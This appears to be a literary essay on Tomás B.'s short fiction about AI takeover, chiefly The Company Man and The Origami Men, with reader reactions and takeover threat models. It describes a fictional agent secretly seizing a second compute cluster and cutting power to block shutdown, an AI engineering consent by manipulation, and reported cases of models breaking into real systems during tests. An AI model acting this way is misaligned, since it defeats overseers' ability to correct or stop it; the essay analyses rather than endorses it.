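# Tomás B.'s short fiction about AI takeover and its aftermath

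## The author, his stories and the ideas they assume

Tomás B. writes short science fiction about the companies that build artificial intelligence and about what becomes of people once a machine has taken charge. He posts on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI risk where readers vote posts up or down. A post's score, called karma, gives more weight to votes from users of higher standing. He also publishes on Substack, a newsletter platform, under the pen name Tomás Bjartur, and has an ebook out. His best-known story, *The Company Man* (2025), is the monologue of an engineer at an AI company. According to Linch's long, admiring review, *Tomás Bjartur* (2026), the story was the fifth most popular post on the forum by April 2026.

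Linch, a Substack essayist, met Tomás B. at a writing residency in Oakland in November 2025. Tomás B. told Linch that he had been stuck in boring web development and quit to write science fiction, just before AI made web development obsolete. In *Tomás B.'s Shortform*, his running page of notes on LessWrong, he more modestly calls fiction on Substack his hobby. He had never been to California before 2025, although *The Company Man* is set in San Francisco and depends on knowing how people in AI companies talk. Linch, who has a professional understanding of AI, found it very hard to fault the science in his stories.

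Linch also wrote that Tomás B. had "only been writing for about a year". That fits the stories he is best known for, but he had posted fiction on LessWrong as early as November 2021, and by then he had abandoned enough novels to know that he disliked writing them.

### The stories

People on LessWrong have long used stories to argue. According to the introduction to *Fiction*, the forum's index of stories, good fiction captures intuitions that are difficult to explain directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer who founded the forum, helped start rationalist fiction, in which the characters reason their way out of trouble and an attentive reader could find the solution before they do. Much of the forum's other fiction resembles hard science fiction, in that the writer takes the rules of some system and follows them to an extreme. AI takeover, meaning an AI gaining control that humans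 cannot take back, is a regular subject. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, which the essayist Gwern posted in 2022, had 407 points in April 2025.

Tomás B.'s early stories did less well than that. The counts below come from the same index as it stood on 6 April 2025.

| Story | Posted | Reading time | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Maker of MIND* | 20 November 2021 | 11 minutes | 110 | 19 |
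| *The Liar and the Scold* | 20 January 2022 | 12 minutes | 102 | 13 |
| *Beauty and the Beast* | 11 June 2022 | 6 minutes | 38 | 8 |
| *Gwerns* | 16 November 2024 | 1 minute | 23 | 2 |

*The Company Man*, a 22-minute read, followed in September 2025 and was more popular than he expected. *The Origami Men* came next. At Inkhaven, a writing residency, he spent the first week on what he calls mostly terrible essays, then wrote very short fiction, and then *Lobsang's Children*. He was fairly happy with that story, though it "wasn't a big hit", and he remained prouder of what he had written before he arrived. Several people there, including Linch, persuaded him to try revising his fiction, which he had hardly been doing.

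In the next table, only the date for *The Company Man* is exact. "By April 2026" marks stories that Linch's review discusses. The source for the premise of *OffVermillion* and the setting of *The Origami Men* is a reader's comment under *Tomas Bjartur* (2026), the LessWrong copy of that review.

| Story | Date | Form and narrator | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Company Man* | 17 September 2025 | Monologue of an AI engineer | He joins a project that he expects to kill everyone |
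| *The Origami Men* | After *The Company Man* | The trappings of satire, with the irony taken out | Life in a world that a superintelligence leads |
| *Lobsang's Children* | Written at Inkhaven; by April 2026 | Secret diary of a Tibetan-American child | The child investigates family secrets and acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of the other) |
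| *That Mad Olympiad* | By April 2026 | First person | Children compete at imitating AI prose, which far outclasses anything human |
| *Our Beloved Monsters* | By April 2026 | Half prompts to a language model, half confessions | People lose their hold on reality, and their independence, to AI systems |
| *The Distaff Texts* | By April 2026 | Letters from an enslaved scholar to a free man | After a catastrophe, scholars dispute which old writings are genuine and which come from a demon |
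| *Customer Satisfaction Opportunities* | By April 2026 | Monologue of a cheaply trained AI model | It watches a restaurant's cameras for ways to raise profits, and slides into romance narration |
| *OffVermillion* | By 2026 | An ordinary person is the protagonist | A reclusive friend values a beautiful virtual world above the real one |

He has also written comedy. In *Harry Potter and the Rules of Quidditch*, Harry proposes a rule change, and the characters argue about whether to redesign the game rationally or respect inherited custom. Linch's friends mistook Ron Weasley's lines for quotations from G. K. Chesterton.

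One reader of Linch's review placed Tomás B. in a group of software engineers, including Theia Vogel, Fernando Borretti and the pseudonymous qntm, whose science fiction has developed separately from the established genre. They draw on Vernor Vinge, Greg Egan and a lot of Jorge Luis Borges, and this reader thinks they are the only ones writing about AI as it now exists.

### The first story

Tomás B. began *The Maker of MIND* for a creative writing contest on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He missed the deadline and posted the story on LessWrong instead.

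The story covers the takeover in a few lines and a joke about JavaScript. On 8 June 2034, a programmer called Bartosz Sumner is writing JavaScript at the office when an AI named MIND tells him that it is now in control and that he no longer needs to work to justify his existence. MIND says he may keep programming but recommends, for his mental health, that he forget JavaScript ever existed. When the narrator later asks what JavaScript was, Sumner cannot answer.

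The main action takes place more than a thousand years later, when nobody has to age or die. The narrator, tired after a decade of playing the evil wizard in a simulated fantasy world, asks MIND for a "rebirth", a treatment that makes the mind fresh and changeable again but leaves the patient more or less the same person. The narrator has heard that it raises the mind's "learning rate", a machine-learning term for how much each training step changes a model. (A reader suggested that "temperature" would be a better word, but withdrew the objection after further thought because a higher learning rate also adds randomness.) MIND suggests a quiet beach town and a house two doors down from Sumner, who has become a historian.

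Sumner takes his new neighbour to meet Eitan Nowak, who led the team behind MIND and has refused rebirth ever since. Nowak hallucinates and barely forms new memories; he and Sumner have had the same argument hundreds of times, sometimes almost word for word. He sees the world he made as an "endless saccharine childhood". MIND may not alter his mind without his active consent, and he refuses to give it, not wanting to please MIND. Sumner asks him to think of the other gods he might have summoned, "the god of torment, the god of nothing at all", and to be grateful that his mistake was not larger.

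The narrator goes back alone and tries a nastier argument. He tells Nowak that MIND does not allow suicide but that rebirth is the nearest thing to it, and that if Nowak acts before Sumner's next visit, he can deny Sumner the credit. Three days later Nowak turns up on the beach, smiling, and asks whether the narrator's new science-fiction game needs a mad scientist.

The narrator never wonders why MIND picked that house. Nowak mentions that MIND was "adamant" that he accept the second visit, but this doesn't seem to matter to the narrator either. A suspicious reader will connect the two and infer that MIND keeps to its rule about consent but gets the consent anyway, by choosing who meets whom and relying on Nowak's misery. This is dramatic irony, in which the reader understands something the narrator misses. Linch thinks Tomás B. relies on it more than any other speculative writer Linch has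 read.

### What the stories take for granted

MIND is a misaligned AI system, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A misaligned system need not be malicious or faulty. It can work perfectly and share most of its makers' aims, as MIND does when it abolishes war and disease, and still differ from them on a point they cannot later correct. Sumner explains that MIND wants people to be happy and, to a degree, free, but above all wants them to stay within its own conception of "human". Nowak had hoped that people would become something greater. MIND will not grant that wish, but it counts the longing as part of human nature and so cannot remove it, and prefers to dull it instead.

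Several readers thought this a very good bargain. One said they would love such an outcome because they thought it more likely that everybody dies. Another wrote that, barring some hidden horror, MIND's world is almost incomprehensibly better than the present one and probably better than most possible futures. Tomás B. answered that the story does not perfectly represent his opinions and that he has a lot of sympathy for "mundane utopias". These readers repeat Sumner's case, which is strong within its limits, but they compare MIND's world with extinction or the present, while Nowak compares it with what his team might have built had they got it right. Both judgements can be correct. Nobody in the story is left to press Nowak's comparison, because the treatment that ends his suffering also softens his defiance.

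A machine that does exactly what one person wants would not guarantee a good outcome either. Bjartur explores this possibility in *The Elect*, a Substack story that readers were discussing by July 2026. It opens with the line "Michael's prison would not impress you" and follows a family living among wonders that a godlike being designs for them. According to one reader who pieced the plot together from hints, each family member has withdrawn to some degree from real people into invented company, and Eliot has done so completely. In this reading, Michael believes that everyone will eventually follow Eliot, and he wants to prevent it by remaking the world, which would kill trillions of people. The same reader found those deaths a little artificial, since a civilisation this advanced ought to keep backups of its people.

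Another reader objected to the psychology. The reader argued that someone in command of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task) would mostly use it for something closer to the best idea the machine could come up with than the best a child could. The reader added that people overestimate how hard humans will defend their culture against progress, because those who mourn the old ways attract attention and those who adapt do not. This second point also counts against Nowak, since Sumner once shared Nowak's longing, accepted rebirth, and now feels only an ache that he compares to nostalgia. How much it counts depends on whether Sumner adapted on his own or MIND changed him.

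The second idea is the instrumental goal, something useful for almost any aim. Computing power, energy and not being switched off would help a machine whether it was trying to cure diseases or do something pointless, so very different systems can have reason to make the same early moves. MIND takes control before it makes anyone happy. It uses the Moon simply as raw material for a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that captures its energy, and Nowak lives on a simulated copy of the Moon.

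Sumner remembers the takeover as so fast that "there is not much of a story". People dispute whether a real one could be so abrupt. Tomás B. strongly believes in the kind of nanotechnology that the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed, in which machines assemble objects molecule by molecule. He suspects that some people who expect a slow transition can do so only by denying that this technology is possible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow" transition as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Tomás B. saw little sign of that pattern in the growth figures at the time. A reader replied that work on single-molecule design keeps advancing, but that nobody has built the universal assembler on which Drexler's plans rest. The reader compared it with the space colonies of the 1970s, which engineers costed in detail but nobody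 built. This is a fair point about the past, but it is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, which is what matters for the stories. Tomás B. half hopes that the disbelief will last, because otherwise the head of an AI company might try to build the assembler.

Recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation of how a machine could get so far ahead. An AI does the research that produces a more capable AI, which does the next round of research better, and so on. Nowak's team "built the machine which built the machine" that ended death and toil, and the engineer in *The Company Man* describes his employer's plan as an AI "that automates the process of training AIs". Outside his fiction, Tomás B. has argued that benchmarks for abilities close to self-improvement probably do more harm than good, because a measure often becomes a target. He likened them to gain-of-function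 research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system in an environment, which consists of a task and a rule for scoring attempts at it. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the system learns what the rule rewards, which may differ from what the designers wanted. At the start of *The Company Man* the narrator improves RL algorithms for a short-video app that hooks small children. After his promotion he builds an RL environment for training agents that will build RL environments themselves. An error in his scoring rule could affect those agents and, through the environments they build, every system trained later.

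## The Company Man: how an AI company's staff talk themselves into building it

The narrator of Tomás B.'s *The Company Man* is an unnamed engineer at a firm called only The Company. On his way to work in San Francisco, he passes people folded over on fentanyl. He calls them "fentanyl zombies" because the phrase helps him stay cold and amused, which he needs because his work on The Company's short-video app makes him feel guilty. He thinks his nice, clever colleagues are worse than he is because they seem to feel no guilt at all. When he was considering suicide, he read a critique that described irony as a kind of anaesthetic, and he took this as a reason to adopt it. He named the resulting attitude "ironic corporate psychopathy" and hasn't needed antidepressants since.

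Then Krishna, a celebrated mathematician at The Company, taps the narrator on the shoulder and says "You're in." The narrator now has a place on The Project, which aims to build an AI that trains better AIs. He is relieved. The pay is enormous, and the harm will now be too large and abstract to picture, which he finds easier to live with than harm to children.

A few months later he brings in Esther, the colleague he is hopelessly in love with. The Project's agents have so far levelled off below the best human researchers. The team collects the changes that worked in small trials and starts a huge training run just after she arrives. For about three months every saved version of the system is better than the last.

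One morning the narrator sees in the logs that the agent is running a second copy of its own training on the short-video team's cluster in Virginia. It gave itself access six hours earlier. He has already written Esther a script, "lastchance", that will try to shut down every training cluster in The Company. He wrote it in a fit of paranoia after finding a security hole that the infrastructure team had missed. He types the command and leaves Esther to press enter.

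Her hand hovers over it. Arden Vox, the chief executive, swears and tells her not to dare, and her hand stops. It has just started to move again when the power goes out. "It was listening," the narrator says.

Vox's phone rings. He tells the caller that it is an honour, promises to fire two people and leaves to catch a jet to London. Krishna lumbers after him, asking whether "she" wants to speak to him too. Esther explains that she was used to doing what she was told. The narrator tells her that the script wouldn't have worked anyway, and apologises for bringing her in, saying he had missed having her around. He loves her and expected the project to kill her, but recruited her because he was lonely. He walks to the park, swaps his whole fortune in a joke cryptocurrency for a pipe and a hit of fentanyl, and folds over like the people on the first page, thinking that it "doesn't seem such a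 bad world after all".

### The narrator's bet

All four have a reason for building the system. The narrator's is a gamble. He thinks the machine will almost certainly kill everyone, but if it doesn't, he expects it to conquer the reachable universe and divide it among The Company's shareholders, leaving him with "uncountable trillions of stars". He tells Esther that this has positive expected value, meaning that the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, add up to a gain for him.

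An example with invented numbers shows what he has to assume. In it, The Project succeeds only if he works on it. Success carries a 99.9% chance that everyone dies and a 0.1% chance that everyone lives and he receives a trillion stars. He values each star at a millionth of an ordinary life, so the whole prize is worth a million lives to him.

| What he counts | Value if he wins | Expected value of building | Value of not building |
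|---|---|---|---|
| Only himself; each star adds as much as the last | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Only himself; no fortune is worth more than ten lives | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Himself and 8 billion others; each star adds as much as the last | About 8 billion | About 8 million | About 8 billion |

The first row is the narrator's. At these odds the prize must be worth more than 1,000 lives to him, and the figure rises as the odds get worse. He would need an unlimited payoff to keep betting however bad the odds became, and it is hard to see how each extra galaxy would keep adding value for a man who wants early retirement and Esther. If he also counts other people, the prize must be worth about eight trillion lives to him. Enough stars might be worth even that, but most people would doubt the arithmetic before they agreed to the bet.

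He could reply that The Project would go ahead without him. That would reduce his responsibility, but not by enough, because if his joining raises the chance of success by one percentage point, the expected number of deaths is still about 80 million. He also needs the machine to reward its maker's shareholders, and he never suggests why it would.

He goes over the bet at his desk to keep depression away, much as he uses the phrase about zombies, and doesn't hold the view because of the arithmetic. Linch describes him as lying to himself about whether he is "ironically" a corporate sociopath or just a sociopath. The ending supports that reading. When the machine gets loose, he still owns his shares and, by his own reasoning, his long shot is still possible, but this gives him no comfort.

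### Esther, Vox and Krishna

Esther has the most respectable reason. She has read widely about the dangers and believes that someone sane must be "in the room" when the important decision comes. For this to work, the moment has to arrive, she has to recognise it and act against her superiors, and the act has to succeed. She gets that moment in an unusually clear form, with one key to press and a colleague telling her what it does. She fails because she has learned to obey. For years she kept quiet about an app she thought harmful, and worked hard on it, to prove herself for the bigger fight. She also put her talent into the system she wanted to restrain.

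The story makes the strategy look a little better than the narrator admits. "lastchance" exists only because a worried insider found a security hole and wrote a script to exploit it. The copy in Virginia ran for six hours before anyone looked at the logs, so an alarm might have given them a better chance than a morning check did. The narrator's remark that the script wouldn't have worked is partly a kindness to Esther. The timing of the power cut suggests he is right, but nobody can know what would have happened if she had pressed the key at once.

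Over lunch he had advised her to leave, telling her that Google and Anthropic at least have "a fig leaf of safety", while The Company has none. She was delighted, and answered that she could then have more impact by staying. By that reasoning, she should always choose the worst employer. The argument holds only if she has some power to change what her employer does, and she had just heard that nobody had managed that at the short-video app.

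Vox used to worry as well. He says he started The Project "as like a safety thing" after reading Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) is presumably the "silly book" he mentions. Then he drank ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew, in Peru and concluded that there is only One Mind, which has got lost and thinks it is many separate creatures, and that a supremely conscious machine will wake it up. This belief doesn't make the machine any safer, but it seems to remove his reason to worry, because if nobody is separate, perhaps nobody really dies. Even someone who accepts the One Mind has no grounds for thinking that a very capable machine must be conscious, or that it would keep people alive to share the awakening. Vox himself first says "It is all me", then, embarrassed, corrects this to "It's all we." Linch notices that characters in these stories keep encountering attractive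 reasons to give up the self, and that giving it up always turns out to be a mistake.

Krishna has no argument for building the AI and is ashamed of his motive. As an adolescent he read about a man whose sexual fetish for baroque architecture had brought him a fine career, until he tried to marry the Palace of Versailles. Krishna deliberately gave himself a fetish for intellectual achievement. It won him first place in the Putnam, a famously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and now he wants to create the most intelligent being that physics allows and marry her. This is roughly what he does to machines at work. He picked a reward that produced good results, and it then led him to a goal no sensible designer would have chosen. He also assumes that she will want him, but when the phone rings, the call is for Vox.

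### What the machine does, and what the narrator says it will do

The plot uses several familiar ideas about takeover. The agents improve through self-play, learning from tasks and data they generate themselves. The narrator tells Esther that all the data is synthetic. Go programs became stronger than any human this way, but Go has rules and a winner. A rule for judging which of two AIs is the better researcher is much harder to write, and Tomás B. doesn't explain how the narrator did it.

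The agent then takes computing resources that nobody gave it, and the power goes out before Esther can shut it down. Both moves serve instrumental goals, so they reveal very little about the system's final goals. Finally, it governs through Vox, a chief executive who obeys gladly and can dismiss staff and open offices without anyone asking why. This part needs no robots or exotic weapons, but it does need Vox, since a less willing executive might have hung up and called the police.

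The narrator also expects the machine to kill everybody, but nothing in the plot shows that it will. He offers only his opinion, which he repeats to Esther at the end. He tells her that the system will run The Company through Vox for as long as that is useful, and says of what follows, "you know my opinion on the matter." By then two people have lost their jobs, but everyone is alive. The story never reveals the machine's goals. A system that meant to look after humanity in its own way, like the one in *The Maker of MIND*, could have acted exactly as this one does. The plot illustrates well how a company might lose control of its system, but it offers no new argument that loss of control leads to extinction.

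### The threshold for self-improvement

Tomás B. had himself argued for a version of The Project's premise years earlier. In a forum comment from before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, he complained that people dismissed recursive self-improvement out of habit. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which needs a critical mass. He thought the "threshold for criticality" was a model that could understand the code that produced it and had some scientific intuition and common sense. Such a model no longer seemed far away to him, though he added that he was no expert in machine learning. Elsewhere he argued that synthetic data and better selection of training data might break the scaling "laws", the observed relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. He thought language models would probably help with both.

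Others in the exchange extended the nuclear comparison. One said the material was not yet enriched enough, because the models of the day wrote code that only sometimes ran, so the reaction would die out in the first generation. Another expected automation and research to speed each other up over years rather than days. This person argued that a single AI could change the timetable by itself only if it improved itself almost as fast as all the humans working on it could, and that it would then presumably be superhuman at other things too.

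*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a more recent mathematical study from the research group Forethought, also complicates the picture of a single threshold. It finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to get than recent economic models implied. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop. If every generation takes three months, progress can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity by any particular date. To reach it, the generations have to shorten quickly. If they took three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and kept halving, infinitely many of them would fit into six months. The Company's system doesn't need growth this extreme, only to be better at breaking into computers than a few tired engineers are at noticing.

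By late 2026 the first half of the premise was no longer speculative, though the evidence differed between companies. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

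The Virginia cluster also has a partial real-world counterpart. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted signs that they were not. They pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. The agent in the story behaves much worse, taking machines for its own training and stopping people from switching it off.

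### What readers made of it

A LessWrong moderator curated the story, selecting it for wider promotion, and wrote that it caught something of how it feels to be alive at a very weird moment. It stayed on the front page for more than a week. Some time after 21 December 2025, it had 785 points and 79 comments, the highest score of any post from that year. *AI 2027*, a detailed and much-discussed forecast of superintelligence, had 676. Only three posts from before 2025 had scored higher than the story, led by Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* with 908, which would make it fourth of all time. Linch ranked it fifth in April 2026, but a few votes could explain the difference, because the next post down had 779.

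One reader felt only disgust and asked what everybody else saw in the story, since they already knew they would dislike such people and had learned nothing new about them. Several commenters replied that the detail was the point. People on the forum often mention the insider who hopes to be in the right place at the right time, or the person who believes in doom but takes the money anyway. One commenter had never seen these types portrayed so thoroughly, and likened the story to a painting and the usual mentions to a one-sentence description of it. Another was studying the narrator to write better villains. A third said that his girlfriend, who rarely reads the forum, came away with more sympathy for people who worry about AI.

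In the most striking reply, a reader said of Krishna that at least two people pushing AI development had privately described weird choices they made at puberty about how to set up their own minds. This is only an anecdote, but Krishna is the one character most readers would have taken for pure invention. The same reader found the story unpleasant for days and said it helped that the author seemed to have a sound moral sense, though the characters had none.

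Tomás B. told the disgusted reader that they had probably come across "an attempt at art you don't like" and were unlikely to get a satisfactory answer. He suggested *The Maker of MIND* as the only story of his that they might not find disgusting. The reader found it interesting, and later said that they had learned a good deal from the other replies but were still far from enjoying *The Company Man*.

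A reader with former colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed an author's note that would call the story a "hate letter" to the big AI companies and some of their staff, compare it with *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film comedy about nuclear war, and admit that the story exaggerates. With the note, this reader would have been excited enough to send the story to those colleagues. Another commenter asked why they couldn't say all this themselves when they shared it. They could, and the story is better without the note, because readers have to catch the narrator excusing himself and the note would partly do that for them. The proposal does identify a real risk, though, which is that an engineer who feels insulted on the first page may stop reading before the moment with Esther's hand on the keyboard.

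Readers differed on whether the portrayal is fair. One found the characters too stereotypical, like internet memes, but had never worked in San Francisco and wondered whether people there were like that. Another thought the characters' motives were true to life. A third had worked for a company they considered destructive and remembered colleagues chatting cheerfully over coffee while "in my head it was just... screaming". The characters are certainly caricatures, but their excuses are less exaggerated than their habits, and Esther's would sound normal at a real company.

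One commenter argued that complicity continues throughout the story because everyone privately knows the work could be catastrophic, but nobody says so in a way that forces the others to acknowledge it. This isn't literally true, because the narrator tells both Vox and Esther that he expects the world to end. But he tells them separately, in a private room at a shisha bar and over lunch, and after each conversation they both go back to work. The four never discuss the danger together until they are standing around his screen, and by then the agent has had six hours.

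A reader also quibbled with the narrator's term for the app's video algorithms, "RL demons", pointing out that "demons" usually refers to inner misalignment, in which a system learns a goal different from the one its training rewards. The reader thought the story was probably about outer misalignment, in which the training rewards the wrong thing. This seems right about the app, which hooks children because doing so scores well. The Project is harder to classify. If its scoring rule favors better successors, grabbing a spare cluster may be exactly what the rule rewards, but the narrator never tells anyone what the rule is.

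The sharpest response was a commenter's continuation of the story, in which the narrator reads *The Company Man* at work. He upvotes it, decides that the author must be a bitter engineer who failed to get a job at Anthropic, and cheers up. Esther has read it too and asks whether they are the bad guys. He reminds her that they are in the room, she relaxes, and they both go back to tuning RL environments.

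## Captive humans and trade between minds: The Origami Men, The Distaff Texts and Lobsang's Children

*The Company Man* ends on the day the machine gets loose, with everyone still alive. *The Origami Men* takes place years after a catastrophe that Alex, its narrator, can describe only as "whatever happened". He lives in a forest city of identical tenements, under a sky that isn't the old one. The trees have black leaves that turn to follow passers-by instead of the sun. Every so often, what looks like a man unfolds, shows a maw in his chest and absorbs somebody without spilling any blood. Then he folds back into shape, hugely fat, smiles blandly and walks away.

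People say the origami men are machines made of machines smaller than cells. Each hungers for one particular person at a particular time, and its teeth don't cut anybody else. Bystanders freeze because they know what happens to people who run. Alex also plays a podcast of two men chatting, sometimes at triple speed, so he can watch the death without taking it in.

Alex works at an "unfactory", taking apart white 1993 Honda Accords fresh from the assembly line. The assembly plant is the unfactory's only customer and buys all its parts there, so the same cars are presumably built and taken apart forever. Other people count bricks, sharpen nails or slaughter rubber cows. The manager's entire job is to tell Alex off for listening to podcasts. After work everyone has to walk a "designated companion animal", such as a cross between a mole and a spider, or it howls at night.

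One evening Alex breaks down shrieking among the trees. Jamie, his best friend and his brother's widow, finds him and sends him to Shaman Bob, who dulls knives with a worn brick and seems to enjoy it. Bob tells him to be a weeper at least once. Weepers throw themselves at the origami men and beg, cry or fight for the victim, to no effect. Alex has only ever gawked. The next victim is a woman in a yellow dress, and this time he forces himself to feel something. He has a vision of himself as a child among surgical instruments, and realises that he cut off his own feelings long before the sky changed. He punches the origami man, pulls at the woman's arm and tells her he is sorry. The machine's maw closes over them both, then pushes him out "like an amoeba does some mote of dust".

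Jamie is more interested in followers, who trail an origami man to wherever it goes. They come back unharmed, and the next day an origami man absorbs them. Sometimes people they know die too, and Jamie suspects those followers had shared what they learned. She can't stop wondering why any of this is happening, so she becomes a follower without telling Alex. An origami man seizes her while she and Alex are out with their animals. This time Alex doesn't fight. He holds her hand and tells her he loves her even more than he loves Gary, his ratchet, and she almost laughs.

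Some weeks later Alex follows one himself. He walks for hours, crosses a ring of bare ground around the city and reaches a clearing where the sky ends. He asks the origami man why its kind conquered humanity. It replies that they didn't: "We purchased you from that-which-claimed-you." It adds that people live as they do because they "have provenance" and can embody "that-which-is-beautiful-to-us", and says it will reap him tomorrow.

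The story turns out to be a letter that Alex plans to leave beyond the ring, where only other followers will find it. They are already doomed and can read it safely. He intends to spend his last day trying not to be beautiful to his owners, though he can't tell whether this rebellion will be part of their show.

One LessWrong reader called this the best story Tomás B. had written, and liked how it hovers on the edge of horror, comedy and tragedy. Another loved his fiction but was confused when Alex told Bob about "the angel on the train", because the story had only called the victim "angelic" and hadn't mentioned a train. Tomás B. seems to have revised the line in response, since Alex now speaks of "the angel who was taken, that man I saw".

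### Why an alien mind might keep people

The usual argument that an AI takeover leads to extinction assumes only that the AI is indifferent to people. It could kill them as a side effect of burning the biosphere for energy or enclosing the Sun. Alex's owners care about people enough to buy, feed and house them, but they value some pattern that living humans can display, and the pattern doesn't require those humans to be happy or free. His owners therefore have a reason to prolong his misery, which an indifferent machine would have ended by killing him.

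In the art trade, "provenance" means the record of ownership that shows an object is genuine. Anyone able to build an origami man could also build imitation people, but might still want real ones for their provenance, as a collector may want an original even when a perfect copy is available. The seller is presumably a superintelligence that humans made, but the story never confirms this.

People on LessWrong have argued over whether a real misaligned AI might keep humans for such a sale. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that it might, using rough estimates. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as digital copies might take a trillionth. A very slight motive could therefore be enough, and the AI needn't care about humans itself,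 because aliens it meets later might pay for them.

The post gives an 85% chance that some such motive exists and an 80% chance that a small one suffices, or roughly 70% for both together. It puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%, with 15 points from industrial expansion, about 5 from killing during the takeover, and about 4 from AIs that actively want people dead. In the other 75% of cases, around 35% of people die, which adds 26 points, so on average about half of humanity dies. These are guesses, and they count only deaths and changes to a person drastic enough to amount to death, so Alex would count as a survivor until his last day. The post acknowledges that fates worse than death are possible but doesn't estimate their likelihood.

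A commenter objected that slightly preferring something doesn't mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the money on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly like the idea of saving Earth and still choose an extra galaxy every time. The post's author replied that "slight caring" meant being willing to give up the small amount of resources needed, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. This clarifies the claim but doesn't show that an AI would resemble those people. The commenter also pointed out that if tiny motives matter, so do tiny motives to do something strange with Earth, such as making it beautiful by a standard that leaves no room for humans. Alex isn't much better off with his owners, even though their standard includes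 humans.

Another critic thought a sale to aliens was unlikely, and expected most such sales to involve a step that people would call death, such as scanning their brains and storing the data. The buyers might run the copies billions of years later, or distort the minds first. Alex can't tell from his memory of the old sky whether he is the original, because a copy would have the same memory. His best evidence that he is the original is that his owners care about provenance.

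*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might spare its makers for the sake of its reputation. If it expects to meet other civilisations, sparing them could show that it can restrain itself. It could let strangers inspect its mind instead, but that would expose its weaknesses, whereas they can see from outside that its makers are thriving. But distant observers may not be able to check how the makers are doing. A friend of the author asked, "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?" The post has no strong answer, and concedes that a long, joyless captivity might be worse than a quick end. The argument also relies on the AI fearing that some outsider will object to cruelty, whereas in *The Origami Men* the outsiders are the customers.

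### Shaman Bob's Stars

After his day as a weeper, Alex complains that feeling things has made life worse and asks why anyone should want anything. Bob stops work for the first time since they met and tells Alex to dream of "the Stars". He seems to mean the deepest values that guide a person. Others can steal them, and their owner can give them away or sell them cheaply, but "you are always You while they guide you." Some captives guess at their captors' Stars and pretend to follow those instead. Bob thinks anyone who changes their Stars is no longer human.

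On this theory of identity, a person survives any change of circumstances but not a change of values. The second half is too strong. People change their deepest values when they lose a faith or have a child, and many look back on it as growth. Alex changes a great deal under Bob's instruction. Bob could answer that Alex only recovered what he had cut away as a boy. But if every good change counts as a recovery and every bad one as a loss, nothing could prove the theory wrong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a change of values destroys something when somebody else imposes it, or when a person makes it only because the old values hurt. That still covers the captives who copy their owners' tastes, and Nowak in *The Maker of MIND*, who accepts rebirth as the nearest thing to suicide.

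Jamie is a harder case. She had told Alex that if he didn't matter then she didn't either, yet she chose a death that would leave him alone. Her love for him conflicted with her need to know why, and Bob's teaching doesn't say which to follow. Bob does distinguish following one's Stars from extinguishing them. Asked whether she wanted to die, Alex says no, she thought the answer was worth dying for. That distinction is a reasonable test, but Alex may not pass it. Early in the story he says he is long past being curious, and Jamie recalls that he used to want to be his brilliant brother. He may be borrowing her question as he once borrowed his brother's ambitions. But the letter is his own idea, and it gives a stranger something that Jamie couldn't safely give him.

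Linch finds the temptation to give up the self throughout these stories. A grieving character might think how nice it would be to have no self to grieve, while others face superhuman persuasion or a seductive ideology. In a duller version, Alex uses podcasts to escape the pain by hardly being there. Linch thinks losing the self is always a mistake, which fits Alex well but Nowak less well, because Nowak is plainly happier afterwards.

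### Letters from a loyal slave

In *The Distaff Texts* the captor is a man. Long after a "fall", an enslaved scholar writes to a free one about which old books were written by humans and which are the work of a demon called Belial. Belial is surely AI writing, as one reader suggested. The scholars, who call themselves bibliognosts, build "concordances", accounts of the past that make the surviving books fit together. They prize *zìqià*, Mandarin for self-consistency, but a false account can also be consistent. The narrator's master attributes every book with a woman's name on it to Belial ("distaff" is an old word for the female side), so no woman's book can be evidence against his account.

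Others have looked for better evidence. Abraxas Sinnclare judged books by their paper and ink until he did no better than chance in a blind test. Julian Agusta, whom the narrator teasingly calls a numerologist, has servants type thousands of books into an ancient computer. The computer turns the words into numbers and calculates a signature, which has something to do with how often each word occurs. Nine in ten of the books have this signature. The reader who identified Belial compared the method to Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text.

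A signature like this can only sort books into two piles. Julian calls the larger pile Belial's because he assumes that the demon wrote most of what survives. The calculation would be the same if he swapped the labels, so he needs at least one book whose origin he knows from other evidence. Readers of the story have one in *The Approach to Al-Mu'tasim*, a novel that the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges invented and reviewed in real life. In the story, the free scholar owns a copy of the novel and believes it is genuine. The narrator suspects that Borges wrote the review and Belial wrote the novel, and Julian's method correctly gives the same result.

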